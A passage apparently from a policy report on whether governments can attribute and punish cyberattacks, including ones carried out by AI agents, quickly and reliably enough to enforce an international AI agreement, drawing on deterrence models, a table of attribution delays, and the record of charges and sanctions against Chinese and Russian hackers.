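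These results assume that attackers know roughly how good the victim's forensics are. Better information also makes retaliation more accurate, so the victim may still be better off overall. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), the practical lesson is to improve detection and identification together.

In the model, adding a harsher penalty to the victim's options always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because a victim unsure who is responsible may use the milder penalty where it would otherwise have used the harsh one. Penalties that rise with the seriousness of a violation are useful for other reasons, and they can avoid this problem if the agreement bases them on what the violator did and doesn't let allies reduce them whenever they have doubts.

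### Committing to retaliate in advance

Retaliation can't prevent an attack that has already happened, so the victim weighs only the benefit of hitting the guilty party against the risk of hitting an innocent one. As a result, it retaliates less than deterrence requires. It would do better to commit to a retaliation policy beforehand, for example by publishing a doctrine and penalising commanders who depart from it. In the model, no attacker attacks more often when the victim can commit in this way, and attackers generally attack less.

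But the victim shouldn't always promise more retaliation. In an example with one suspect, the evidence can be absent, middling or strong. Middling evidence appears a third of the time whether or not there was an attack. Without a commitment, the victim retaliates half the time after either middling or strong evidence, and the suspect attacks at every chance. The best commitment is to retaliate three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after middling evidence, which deters the suspect whenever its gain from attacking is small. Retaliating after middling evidence doesn't deter the suspect, because it faces the same risk of that retaliation whether or not it attacks.

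This counts against a well-known proposal by Clarke and Knake to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack launched from their territory. A server's location is weak evidence of who is behind an attack. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, in The National Interest, points out that across-the-board threats of retaliation are better suited to nuclear deterrence, where there is hardly any chance of hitting the wrong adversary. Baliga told Kellogg Insight that "when there's a lot of noise, you might actually want to back off".

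The parties to an AI agreement could decide how much evidence is enough to justify penalties, and what those penalties are, before they know who the first violator will be. This would be easier than agreeing during a crisis, but a government that has promised to impose sanctions can still find reasons not to.

### Claims of strength

A commitment deters only if attackers believe the victim can carry it out. A state that plans to retaliate by hacking has trouble proving that it can, because once it reveals the software flaw it would exploit, the target can fix it. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019), in *Deterrence and Cheap Talk*, asked whether unverifiable claims can help. Their model has one attacker and a victim whose capacity to retaliate is either high or low. The victim can claim either level without penalty.

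Full honesty is impossible because if attackers believed every claim a victim made about its strength, the victim would have a reason to lie. Partial honesty can last under some conditions. Strong victims always claim strength, while weak ones sometimes claim it and sometimes admit weakness. With one set of illustrative numbers, partial honesty reduces the probability of attack from 77.2% to 71.5%.

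Admitting weakness deters the attacker more than claiming strength does. A victim that has claimed strength retaliates whatever the evidence, so the attacker gains little by holding back, and the model's formulas imply that it attacks 87% of the time. After an admission of weakness, the victim retaliates only when the evidence suggests an attack, and the attack rate falls to 41%. As in the model with several suspects, punishment deters only to the extent that it depends on guilt.

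With different numbers, signalling *raises* the probability of attack from 26.0% to 72.9% but still leaves the victim slightly better off, because it retaliates by mistake less often and more of the attacks come when it is strong and gains most from responding. The published version, *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (2022), reports both effects. These calculations prove that such outcomes are possible but don't show how common they are. An increase in attacks would defeat the purpose of an agreement meant to reduce violations, and even in the first example the reduction is small.

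### Do high stakes make attribution easier?

These models treat the quality of the evidence as fixed, but in practice it depends on how hard the victim looks. The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that attribution gets easier as the stakes rise. Victims are more willing to pay for a long investigation, and to risk a diplomatic crisis to punish the attacker, after an attack on something valuable than after a petty theft. An ambitious attack also requires more preparation and deception, which gives the attacker more chances to make a revealing mistake. Lindsay used this argument to explain why minor anonymous attacks are common and major ones are rare.

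The attacker's uncertainty supports the argument. Lin (2016) points out in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* that attackers can't be confident of staying hidden, and that the risk of being identified makes deterrence possible. If Lindsay is right, an agreement could rely on attribution for the worst uses of AI, provided that punishment after the fact is acceptable at all.

The record on whether high stakes improve attribution is mixed. In the 1998 intrusions, they led to a hasty accusation and a large investigation, which later found the teenagers. Stuxnet hit one of Iran's most valuable facilities, but Iran couldn't investigate an attack it hadn't noticed. High stakes can also help a government identify a culprit without making it willing to accuse that culprit publicly. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, describes the theft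 of tens of millions of sensitive personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management. Many people held China responsible, but the US government had not publicly accused it.

Even when the stakes are high, the victim may also be unable to tell what the intruder intended. *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'* argues that it is hard to judge how culpable an attacker is because hacking operations have many stages and can serve several purposes. If the victim finds A's agent inactive in its grid, it may know the agent is A's but not whether A was spying or preparing a blackout. The victim needs to know which in order to choose a proportionate response.

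Cheap, automated attacks pose a further problem for Lindsay's argument, which depends on victims finding each important case worth investigating. If tracing an intrusion costs $1 million, nobody will trace a $50,000 theft. An operator whose AI agents commit 10,000 such thefts can therefore take $500 million without any single theft being worth investigating.

The argument also relies on attacks being difficult to carry out. When only a few states can break into a power grid, the sophistication of an attack narrows the list of suspects. If an AI agent can do the skilled work, the list grows. Suppose that the evidence is four times as likely if suspect A is responsible as if any particular other suspect is, and that all suspects attack equally often. The victim can then be 80% sure that A is guilty if there is one other suspect, but only 50% sure if there are four others. If many operators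 use the same open-weight model, identifying the model won't shorten the list much.

Automation helps investigators in one respect, because thousands of runs of the same agent may share servers, habits and ways of moving money. If investigators can link the runs, they have one case worth $500 million, and Lindsay's argument applies again. But an agent can easily vary its methods between runs. Lindsay's argument therefore seems strongest for a single large attack by a state with an obvious motive, especially if the state wants concessions and has to say what they are. It is weaker for many small attacks, and for serious attacks that have become easy enough for many people to carry out.

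Attacks that nobody can trace can still be discouraged. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* lists four mechanisms: punishment, denial, norms and entanglement, where the attack would also harm the attacker. It finds that attribution problems do not greatly hinder the last three. For the automated thefts, using these three mostly means better defences, or a provider that notices the agents and stops them.

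### Evidence that other governments accept

The victim of a grid attack may be certain that A did it and still have to convince its allies. Governments publish little that would help convince them. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Paulus, 2023), a study for the German think tank now called interface, compared 164 official attributions by the United States (109), Germany (32), Australia (17) and Japan (6). All described the operation, often including its targets and timing. Only some mentioned technical evidence or cited sources, although this became slightly more common over time. Governments stated how confident they were in only a few cases.

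Without a stated confidence level, an ally can't tell whether the accuser is 60% or 95% sure. In Baliga's model, the decision to retaliate depends on this difference. Governments have instead tended to gather support by making accusations jointly with like-minded countries, a practice Paulus found to be increasingly common. A joint statement may show that several governments have examined the evidence, or only that they are on good terms, so states outside the group have little reason to find it persuasive.

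Governments withhold evidence mainly to protect their methods of collecting it. In *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution*, a joint project of American and Chinese institutes, Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022) give another reason for distrust. US attributions vary in timing, language and issuing agency, so the accused state may see them as unfounded or politically motivated.

Accused states routinely deny responsibility, and they lose little by doing so when the evidence is secret. Russia at first denied any involvement when soldiers without insignia entered Ukraine in March 2014, and the origin of a computer program is much easier to hide than that of a soldier. A state can also claim that someone framed it. Because Western governments already suspect China, other hackers have a reason to route attacks through Chinese computers, and Chinese hackers can point to this when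 they deny an attack. The more aggressive a state's reputation, the more plausible this defence becomes, because others have more reason to frame it.

A private complaint might get a more useful answer. Levite and colleagues take as a model the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which followed years of ships and aircraft dangerously "bumping" each other. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and officials met every year to review them. A government could discipline a reckless captain without admitting anything in public. The US-China channel for AI incidents might work similarly for accidents and unauthorised acts. But if A's leaders ordered the grid attack, they would mainly learn from the evidence in a private complaint how to avoid detection next time.

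### An independent attribution body

International organisations check compliance with nuclear and chemical weapons agreements. One of them, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, has named perpetrators of attacks in Syria. Cyberspace has no equivalent. Davis and colleagues, in work sponsored by Microsoft, proposed a standing organisation that would investigate major cyberattacks and publish its findings, evidence and degree of confidence, but would have no power to punish anyone.

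Davis and colleagues' most unusual recommendation is to give states no formal representation in the attribution organisation. Governments often make accusations for political reasons and then can't show their evidence, so people would distrust an organisation that included them. Private companies and researchers have traced many attacks without secret intelligence. Davis and colleagues accept that the organisation would sometimes be unable to reach a conclusion that an intelligence agency could.

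Such a body could raise the chance of punishment even if it identified no culprit that governments couldn't. If its findings persuaded hesitant allies to act five times out of six instead of half the time, A's chance of punishment in the earlier example would rise from 36% to 60%.

Published evidence helps other potential victims defend themselves, as Davis and colleagues note, but it also shows attackers which mistakes to avoid. Allies who get used to waiting for the body's verdict may refuse to act without one, and A could present every inconclusive investigation as an acquittal. Attackers would then have an incentive to choose methods that only intelligence agencies can trace.

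A body for AI violations would also have to establish that the attacker used AI. The AI provider's records would often be the most useful evidence. Companies might share them, but they have customers and reputations to protect, and a company could not be the sole judge of its own model's role. If A's military runs the model on its own computers, the body would have to ask A for the records.

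## How long do governments take to attribute state cyber operations?

In the grid attack example, a penalty after one year deterred state A, but a penalty after three years did not. Cyber operations offer the best evidence of how long real governments take to name a culprit. According to Segal's *Tracking State-Sponsored Cyber Operations*, governments rarely accused one another publicly of hacking before 2014 but have often done so since.

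### Three clocks

People who quote a figure for the speed of attribution may be timing any of three things:

- *Time to discovery* runs from the start of an operation until the victim, a security company or an intelligence service notices it.
- *Time to technical attribution* runs from discovery until someone links the operation to a known group or tool.
- *Time to official attribution* runs from discovery until a government or international body publicly names the culprit.

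The attribution delay is the time to discovery plus the time to official attribution. Technical attribution usually comes somewhere in between.

The WannaCry attack of 12 May 2017 locked computers in more than 150 countries and demanded payment to unlock them, so the victims discovered it at once. Ten days later the security company Symantec linked it to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. The US government formally blamed North Korea on 19 December, seven months after the attack.

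In the SolarWinds case, most of the delay came before discovery. Intruders hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network management software, which customers began installing in March 2020. The operation was discovered only in December. On 5 January 2021, less than a month later, four US agencies said the intruders were probably Russian.

How soon an operation is discovered depends largely on whether it causes damage that people notice. The *EU Media Reporting Tracker* from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led from Heidelberg, finds that the media report attacks that wipe data or overload websites much sooner than other operations.

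Even the start of an operation can be ambiguous. At the beginning of November 2026, Belarusian and pro-Ukrainian hackers said they had wiped servers at Russia's statistics agency over the weekend, about six months after first gaining access (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russia's statistics agency confirms cyberattack claimed by Belarusian and Ukrainian hackers*). The time to attribution was therefore a day or two counted from the wiping, or about six months counted from the break-in. An agreement that bans AI agents from other states' grids should use the longer measure, because the violation starts with the break-in.

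### What EuRepoC counts

EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, a separate tool, measures the time from the start of each incident to its public attribution, using incidents the project has covered since 2022. Most attributions come within four months. Official and legal attributions tend to come later than other kinds, and some take 50 months or more.

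This does not mean that governments usually name a culprit within four months, because EuRepoC counts every attribution separately, whoever makes it. Besides official statements and indictments, the count includes security companies' reports, leaks to the press and *self-attribution*, where perpetrators claim an attack. Suppose hackers claim an attack on the day it happens, two security companies link them to a state after two and three months, and the victim's government accuses that state after fourteen. Three of the four attributions then fall within four months and the median is two and a half months, even though official attribution took fourteen.

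Attackers who identify themselves shorten the typical time to attribution, but their claims don't necessarily reveal which state, if any, was responsible. Ransomware gangs usually identify themselves because they want the victim to pay. In *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger (2026) count 41 ransomware attacks in EU member states in 2025, 23 of which were publicly attributed to a gang. Most such attributions do not include a country of origin.

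EuRepoC also finds that attribution has become faster on average. Some of this improvement may be temporary, because an operation counts toward the average only after someone has attributed it. If a government attributes a 2021 intrusion next year, the average will rise again.

The same problem makes it hard to tell how many attackers escape attribution altogether. According to the tracker, the vast majority of incidents eventually receive some attribution. In February 2026, however, Bendiek and colleagues referred to a pattern in which most incidents have none, though some of those will be attributed later. Operations that are never attributed have no delay to measure, but they lower the chance of punishment, which matters more to A than the delay does.

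### What determines the timing of American accusations

Governments' own accusations, taken alone, are better evidence of what governments do. For the Stanford thesis *Strategic Publicity?*, Lee (2021) collected the US government's public attributions to other states from 2010 to 2020, with data on their timing. Lee concluded that they do not come from a unified policy process. They reach the public through four channels, which roughly correspond to warnings for network defenders (technical), indictments (criminal), statements by senior officials (official policy) and officials talking to the press (unofficial policy).

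The measured delay depends heavily on which channel of attribution is counted. Lee studies two cases. In Operation Ababil, Iranian hackers overloaded the websites of American banks. Newspapers were reporting by January 2013 that US officials blamed Iran, but the Justice Department announced charges only in March 2016. The second case is Dragonfly 2.0, a Russian campaign of intrusions into energy companies. The United States blamed the Russian government in a technical alert in March 2018, and prosecutors unsealed charges in March 2022.

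Lee tested whether the timing of attribution depended on relations between the United States and the accused state, American domestic politics, or earlier attribution by private companies. None had a systematic effect. In both case studies, the timing depended on organisational factors specific to the accusing agency.

This is one thesis about one country, and a factor with no systematic effect can still matter in a particular case. In May 2014 the United States unsealed charges against five Chinese army officers while it was preparing for a presidential summit with China, and cybersecurity moved up the agenda. But if Lee is right, A's leaders can't count on good relations with the victim to postpone an accusation. An agreement that assigns attribution to one body with a fixed procedure might also reduce the delay, since part of it seems to come from how agencies work.

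### Twelve operations

The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) lists attacks on the United States and the official documents attributing them, including the first statements on SolarWinds and on the theft of data through Microsoft Exchange email servers. Kuehn (2023) cites the US statement of 10 May 2022 on the attack that disabled Viasat's satellite modems as Russia invaded Ukraine. Bendiek and colleagues are the source for several of the recent European cases. SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Romania Attributes 2025 Government Cyberattack to Russian-Linked Turla* (2026) cover the two latest cases.

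| Operation | Began | Official attribution | Attribution delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, destruction of data | Autumn 2014 | US blames North Korea, 19 December 2014 | 1 to 3 months |
| WannaCry, ransomware | 12 May 2017 | US and allies blame North Korea, 19 December 2017 | 7 months |
| NotPetya, destruction of data | 27 June 2017 | UK and US blame Russia, 15 February 2018 | 7½ months |
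| SolarWinds, spying | March 2020 | US says probably Russian, 5 January 2021 | 9 to 10 months |
| Microsoft Exchange, data theft | January 2021 | US and allies blame China, 19 July 2021 | About 6 months |
| Viasat, disabled modems | 24 February 2022 | US, UK and EU blame Russia, 10 May 2022 | 2½ months |
| Czech foreign ministry, spying | 2022 | Czechia blames China, 28 May 2025 | About 3 years |
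| German air traffic control, intrusion | August 2024 | Germany blames Russia, December 2025 | 16 months |
| Norwegian dam, opened floodgates | April 2025 | Norway blames pro-Russian hackers, August 2025 | 4 months |
| Polish power grid, failed sabotage | December 2025 | UK and EU blame Russia, July 2026 | Over 6 months |
| Romanian government body, attack | December 2025 | Romania blames Russia-linked group, November 2026 | 11 months |
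| QTFY, scanning and data theft | May 2018 | US names Chinese contractor, 26 August 2026 | Over 8 years |

The median delay is a little over seven months. Most of these cases are well known and may have received more investigators and political attention than others, so the typical delay could be longer.

In six of the operations (Sony, WannaCry, NotPetya, Viasat, the dam and the Polish grid), the attackers disrupted something or tried to, and governments named a culprit within eight months each time. SolarWinds, Exchange, the Czech ministry and QTFY involved spying or theft, and attribution took from about six months to more than eight years. If A's agent caused a blackout, an accusation would therefore probably come within a year, but an agent that got into the grid and stayed inactive might go unattributed for much longer.

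With the numbers used earlier for the grid attack, the longest delay that still deterred A was just under three years. Ten of the twelve accusations came well within that time, but penalties can take longer. Bendiek and Schulze's *Attribution* (2021) points out that the EU first imposed sanctions for WannaCry and NotPetya in July 2020, more than three years after the attacks. A penalty that late would no longer deter A in the example.

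The measured delay can vary greatly depending on which document is treated as the first official attribution. The FBI named North Korea 25 days after the Sony attack became public, but the Congressional Research Service cites an indictment from February 2021. Counting from that indictment would give a delay of more than six years.

The delay also depends on which government makes the accusation. Ukraine, the main victim of NotPetya, blamed Russian security services within days. The table uses the British and American statements, which came more than seven months after the attack, because an agreement that depends on allies to impose penalties has to wait until those allies are convinced.

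### Eight years of QTFY

The longest delay in the table concerns a group of Chinese contractors. On 26 August 2026, the US Justice Department and the FBI announced that they had disabled two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter, by seizing their internet domains, MeriTalk reported. QScan searched large numbers of networks for weaknesses and exploited them. QTRouter hid the source of the attacks by sending traffic through hijacked devices.

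An advisory published the same day, FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), attributed the group to Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, a company founded in 2018 that has business relationships with units of China's Ministry of State Security. The advisory's timeline runs from an unsuccessful attempt to get into the US Department of Energy's network in May 2018 to one against an election system in June 2026. In May 2024 the group took data from more than 300 organisations worldwide.

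The attribution delay was therefore more than eight years for the first attempt, 27 months for the thefts of May 2024, and about two months for the last attempt. If a state repeatedly violates an AI agreement, its leaders may likewise have to answer for many old violations and a few recent ones at the same time. The penalty for the recent ones would then come soon after the violations.

The advisory doesn't say when investigators identified the group, and they may have done so long before the eight years were up. Some victims noticed the attacks early. An email account with "qtfy" in its name received abuse complaints in November 2019 and August 2020, the second about an attack on a healthcare organisation. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) reports that the telecoms company Lumen had been tracking the network for a year when it published a description in August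 2026.

Networks of this kind often operate for a long time before a government disrupts them. Uren compares QTFY with two other botnets (networks of hijacked devices) that served Chinese state hackers. The US government disrupted one in December 2023, after almost two years of operation, and the other in September 2024, after more than four. Charges against individuals can also come years after the hacking begins. In March 2025 the Justice Department charged employees of i-Soon, another Chinese contractor, with hacking that had begun around 2016.

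### Why official attribution takes months

In one case, investigators identified the culprits immediately. On 13 April 2018 Dutch counter-intelligence caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, in a car near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The car contained equipment for hacking into the organisation's network. The men had arrived on Russian diplomatic passports, and the evidence included a receipt for a taxi ride from a GRU barracks to a Moscow airport.

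The Dutch government announced all this on 4 October, almost six months later. In the meantime it decided whether and how to go public, and joined Britain and the United States in asking other governments to speak out too. The United States charged seven Russian officers the same day. By the next day, seventeen other states and two international organisations had given some form of support.

Most cases start with slower forensic work. According to the Congressional Research Service, US investigators study the intruder's methods and malicious code, trace the servers that controlled the code, consider who had a motive, and test competing explanations. They then rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. High confidence means they see no viable alternative and consider the matter beyond reasonable doubt.

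Hasty attributions can be wrong. Islamic State was the first suspect in the 2015 attack on the French broadcaster TV5 Monde, and investigators only later recognised a false-flag operation. Experts can also disagree about which agency of a state was responsible. In February 2026 Bendiek and colleagues linked the attack on the Polish grid to Sandworm, a GRU unit. SC Media reported that in July the UK and the EU blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, a different Russian agency. The disagreement does not affect sanctions on Russia as a whole, but sanctions on individual officers could hit the wrong people.

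*Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* identifies protecting sources as a reason for withholding evidence. The same concern can also delay an accusation. Accusing intruders warns them that someone is watching, and they may then change their methods or abandon the operation, so an agency that is still learning from an intrusion has a reason to wait. The Dutch had little to lose from such a warning because they had caught the officers in person.

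*Legal review* matters most when a government plans to impose a penalty. People can challenge EU sanctions against them before the European Court of Justice, so governments need evidence that will stand up there. Bendiek and Schulze note that this requirement limits the use of secret intelligence. In most countries, courts don't review the evidence behind a simple public accusation.

Eichensehr (2020) proposes changing that with a rule of international law requiring public attributions to include enough evidence for others to cross-check them. The United States, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have opposed such standards. Meeting them would probably delay attribution, but the delay could be worthwhile. In the earlier example, when allies acted on only half of the victim's accusations, the expected punishment after one year was 8.8, too low to deter A from an attack worth 10.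 If better evidence persuaded them five times out of six but took nine months longer to assemble, the expected punishment would be 12.6, enough to deter A.

*Coordination among allies* is especially slow in the EU, where sanctions need unanimous agreement. Attribution is still up to each member state, and only a few have both the ability to attribute attacks and the political will to share what they find. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, coordinate their accusations faster. In 2025 EuRepoC recorded no joint attribution of a specific attack on an EU target, according to Bendiek and colleagues. That December, nine EU members joined a US-led advisory linking two hacker groups to the Russian state. Denmark didn't take part, but nine days later it blamed both groups for attacks on Danish organisations.

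Waiting for allies to join an accusation is still worthwhile. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions* explains that the coalitions formed over WannaCry and NotPetya made accusations based on undisclosed evidence easier to believe. Romania coordinated with EU and NATO partners before accusing Turla, the Russia-linked group, in November 2026. Russia's embassy replied that Moscow did not control the attack and that Romania had provided no evidence.

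The last factor is *political timing*, which depends on what a government wants from an accusation. If it wants to help potential victims defend themselves, it should publish quickly and in technical detail. If it wants to establish that a certain kind of attack is unacceptable, it may prefer to wait for a clear case and for other states to join in. It may also hold an accusation back during a diplomatic crisis or save it for a negotiation. Lee's finding suggests that relations with the accused state don't shift the timing in any regular way, but Lee studied only accusations that the US government made, so diplomatic considerations could still explain why some accusations were never made.

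### What better technology could shorten

Technology could shorten the time to discovery more than any other stage of attribution. In the SolarWinds case, about nine of the nearly ten months to attribution passed before anyone exposed the operation. Better records of network activity, and software that picks out suspicious patterns in them, could shorten that time. They would help less with attacks like WannaCry, which victims notice immediately.

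Technical attribution is often fast already. When Microsoft disclosed the attacks on Exchange servers on 2 March 2021, it blamed a group it called Hafnium, which it described as state-sponsored and operating from China. The United States and its allies took another four and a half months to accuse China. Even instant forensics would have saved very little of that time. Many security companies are more cautious and give a hacking group a code name without naming a state.

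Connecting the hackers to a government is harder to automate. Lin distinguishes between identifying the machine, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible. Forensic tools are most useful for identifying the machine. Kuehn argues that today's uncertainty is less about technology than about the links between the perpetrators and the government they work for. Technical evidence can sometimes help establish those links. In the QTFY case, distinctive browser identifiers on connections from China indicated that Chinese government personnel had used QTRouter.

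Technology helps less when a government already knows who is responsible but is protecting a source, waiting for lawyers or trying to persuade its allies. It could still help by producing evidence that the government can publish without exposing the source. The Dutch had such evidence in 2018 and still took almost six months.

An AI agreement that fixed the standard of proof in advance would save time, and it could also set a deadline for official attribution. A deadline of eight months from discovery would have been long enough for all six disruptive attacks in the table. For the quieter operations, a deadline would have been little use until someone noticed the intrusion.

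## Have public attribution and sanctions changed what state hackers do?

Governments have often named a culprit within a year, at least for disruptive attacks. It is harder to establish whether the accused states then changed their behaviour. China's theft of trade secrets from American companies is a useful case because the United States tried charges, threats and an agreement in turn while a security company counted the intrusions.

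### The 2014 charges and the 2015 pledge

On 19 May 2014, the US Justice Department announced charges against five officers of the People's Liberation Army, China's military, for hacking companies including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) describes these as the first public US charges to allege that a foreign state had taken part in hacking. The officers were in China, where American police could not arrest them. A month later, Canada arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had helped military hackers find files on American military aircraft. Later reporting indicated that Chinese officials took this arrest more seriously than the charges against the officers.

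In April 2015 President Obama authorised sanctions on people and companies involved in serious hacking, and by September newspapers were reporting that his administration might use them against China. On 25 September, during a state visit by President Xi, the two governments announced a pledge not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give their companies a competitive advantage (The White House, *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States*, 2015). They also set up a twice-yearly dialogue and a hotline. The text contains no penalty for breaking the pledge and no procedure for deciding whether someone had. Obama separately threatened sanctions against Chinese hackers who continued (Spetalnick and Martina, *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*, 2015).

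The pledge did not cover ordinary spying on governments, and whether a theft broke it depended on the intended use of the data. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study of Chinese hacking by the security company FireEye, gives the example of navigational technology, which has both military and commercial uses. Outsiders who catch a hacker copying files about such technology usually can't tell which use the hacker's employer has in mind. An accuser would therefore have had to prove the purpose of a theft as well as who committed it.

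### Why Chinese intrusions fell

FireEye tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016 it found 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them at American organisations. The number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, mostly through its customers and its own investigations, so some of the decline may reflect better concealment. But concealment is unlikely to explain all of it, because the hackers would have had to become 14 times harder to detect in two years. Even if they had become twice as hard to detect, the five intrusions detected in 2016 would be equivalent to ten in 2014, and the true fall would still be 86%. Some hackers also switched to targets in other countries.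 One group apparently stopped attacking organisations in the United States and broke into others in Taiwan, India and Japan.

The pledge can't have started the decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. The charges against the five officers fit the timing better, but so do other events. Xi was reorganising the military and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends, including for unofficial hacking. Since early 2013, private companies had also been publishing detailed evidence against Chinese military hackers. FireEye credited the reforms, the publicity and American pressure without estimating how much each contributed. Intrusions in other countries also declined, and Hinck and Maurer found no American ally that had brought similar charges, so fear of US prosecutors was probably not the only cause. *Attribution by indictment* also calls the cause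 unclear.

The law professor Jack Goldsmith argued in *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* (2016) that the accusations may also have worked by showing Xi's government what its own units were doing, and so helped it stop hacking it had not authorised. John Carlin, the US official behind the early charges, had said that not everyone in the Chinese government may have known about the thefts. If Goldsmith is right, the accusations helped China's leaders more than they frightened them, and attribution that works this way can stop only violations that a state's leaders don't want.

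The hacking never stopped completely. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. In late 2017 and early 2018, researchers reported that Chinese theft of trade secrets was increasing again, and some thought the work had moved from the PLA to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. In December 2018 the United States charged two men linked to the ministry with taking part in a 12-year hacking campaign, and formally accused China of breaking the pledge. Twelve allies joined in criticising China.

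This first formal accusation came more than three years after the pledge and without sanctions. According to a Washington Post report cited in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (Goldsmith and Williams, 2018), the Trump administration had considered financial sanctions on the Chinese organisations involved, but Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin blocked them because he feared they would derail trade talks. The United States did impose tariffs that year partly because of stolen secrets, but it also cited the trade deficit and barriers to the Chinese market, so China had little reason to think that ending the thefts would end the tariffs.

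### Charges and sanctions against other states

Hinck and Maurer collected 24 US criminal cases, made public between 2014 and 2019, in which prosecutors alleged, or there was reason to suspect, that a foreign state was behind hacking or online influence operations. The cases named 93 people. Seven cases concerned Chinese hackers, seven Iranians, six Russians, three Syrians and one a North Korean. Only 6% of those charged had been arrested. Hinck and Maurer concluded that the charges didn't appear to harm these states enough to make them stop. But they did not compare the cases with similar operations that led to no charges, so their study can't show whether there would have been more hacking without the charges.

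The charges did affect individuals and companies. Canada arrested Karim Baratov, who had helped Russian intelligence officers break into Yahoo accounts, and he received a five-year sentence in the United States. The Chinese contractor Boyusec disbanded a month after prosecutors unsealed charges against three of its employees. When Western governments published the names of several Russian military intelligence officers in 2018, private investigators used the names to find a vehicle registration list that appeared to expose 305 more. A security service can recover from such losses by hiring another contractor or being more careful. Exposure can also provoke more hacking. Russian officers hacked the World Anti-Doping Agency and the chemical weapons inspectors in The Hague while both were investigating Russia, apparently to discredit them.

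Sanctions are a somewhat heavier penalty, since they can freeze assets and cut people off from foreign banks. Chatham House's *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (2026) examines the criminals, activists and companies that hack on Russia's behalf. It explains that sanctions on these proxies rest on the assumptions that personal consequences deter individuals, that sanctions show resolve, and that repeatedly sanctioning proxies makes it harder for a state to recruit and keep them. The effect of these sanctions is difficult to measure.

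In September 2025 the British defence think tank RUSI brought together officials and researchers from Britain, the United States and the EU to assess cyber sanctions. The sanctions' practical impact is highly uneven, according to Computer Weekly's *Effective cyber sanctions require a joined-up approach, says Rusi*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Cyber Ecosystems Weakened by Sanctions, Report Reveals* reports limited evidence that EU sanctions cause much financial disruption. One reason is that the EU doesn't adequately track whether the people it sanctions lose access to money or equipment, as Help Net Security's *Sanctions won't stop cyberattacks, but they can still "bite"* explains. The participants also thought late sanctions become largely symbolic.

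Other recent assessments are also uncertain. Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking cyber deterrence in a multipolar world*, find it unclear whether deterrence measures have meaningfully reduced the frequency, scale or severity of attacks. At a workshop during Geneva Cyber Week in May 2026, officials and company representatives valued public accusations as a way of answering to victims and voters, but the effect on attackers' behaviour was "not clear, and potentially waning", according to the Stimson Center's *Attribution and Responsive Action* (2026). These judgements come from people who work on the problem, but are based on little measurement.

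### Disruption or heavier penalties

Some American strategists conclude that threats can't stop hacking that falls short of armed conflict, because rivals hack each other every day and no single theft is worth a war. They want states to continuously watch attackers inside the attackers' own networks and disrupt their operations early. They call this *persistent engagement*, and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, adopted it in 2018.

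State hacking continued after prosecutors had charged 93 people, which supports doubts about whether criminal charges deter it. Disruption can work even when its targets don't fear punishment. For example, the US shut down QTFY's platforms by seizing the group's internet domains.

But in 2018 Goldsmith and Williams found no public evidence of how well disruption at the source worked, and they warned that it could provoke retaliation. The intrusions it requires can also look like preparations for an attack. To stop state A's AI agents at the source, the victim might have to break into the computers of A's military. Breaking in would be a form of real-time monitoring without A's consent, and an agreement against AI-run intrusions would probably prohibit the victim from using AI agents to do it.

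In *Beyond Denial*, a report for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Siebens and Pytlak (2025) think governments have given up on punishment too soon. They think deterrence in cyberspace depends mainly on political resolve. Governments rarely specify which acts they will punish, and they respond inconsistently when one occurs. They often find that a serious penalty would hurt them more than it would help. They also spy on other states and don't want to be punished as harshly for it. Without clear limits, attackers keep testing what they can get away with.

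The Microsoft-funded Stimson Center report also expresses doubt that better defences deter much. A hacker who fails loses little and learns something about the target, whereas an army that fails to take a fortress loses soldiers.

The 2015 pledge is some evidence that heavier penalties could work, because China agreed to it when the United States was close to imposing sanctions. But governments have had reasons to avoid such penalties for more than a decade, and attackers know it. Sanctions on China could bring retaliation against American companies that depend on the Chinese market, and states already under heavy sanctions have less to lose from new ones.

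CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* proposes sustained joint pressure, backed by the threat of penalties. It calls public accusations useless without follow-up. Its model is the Western effort in the 1990s to persuade China not to sell missiles. Officials from several countries raised the issue at every meeting for years, and shared satellite images and other intelligence to support their case.

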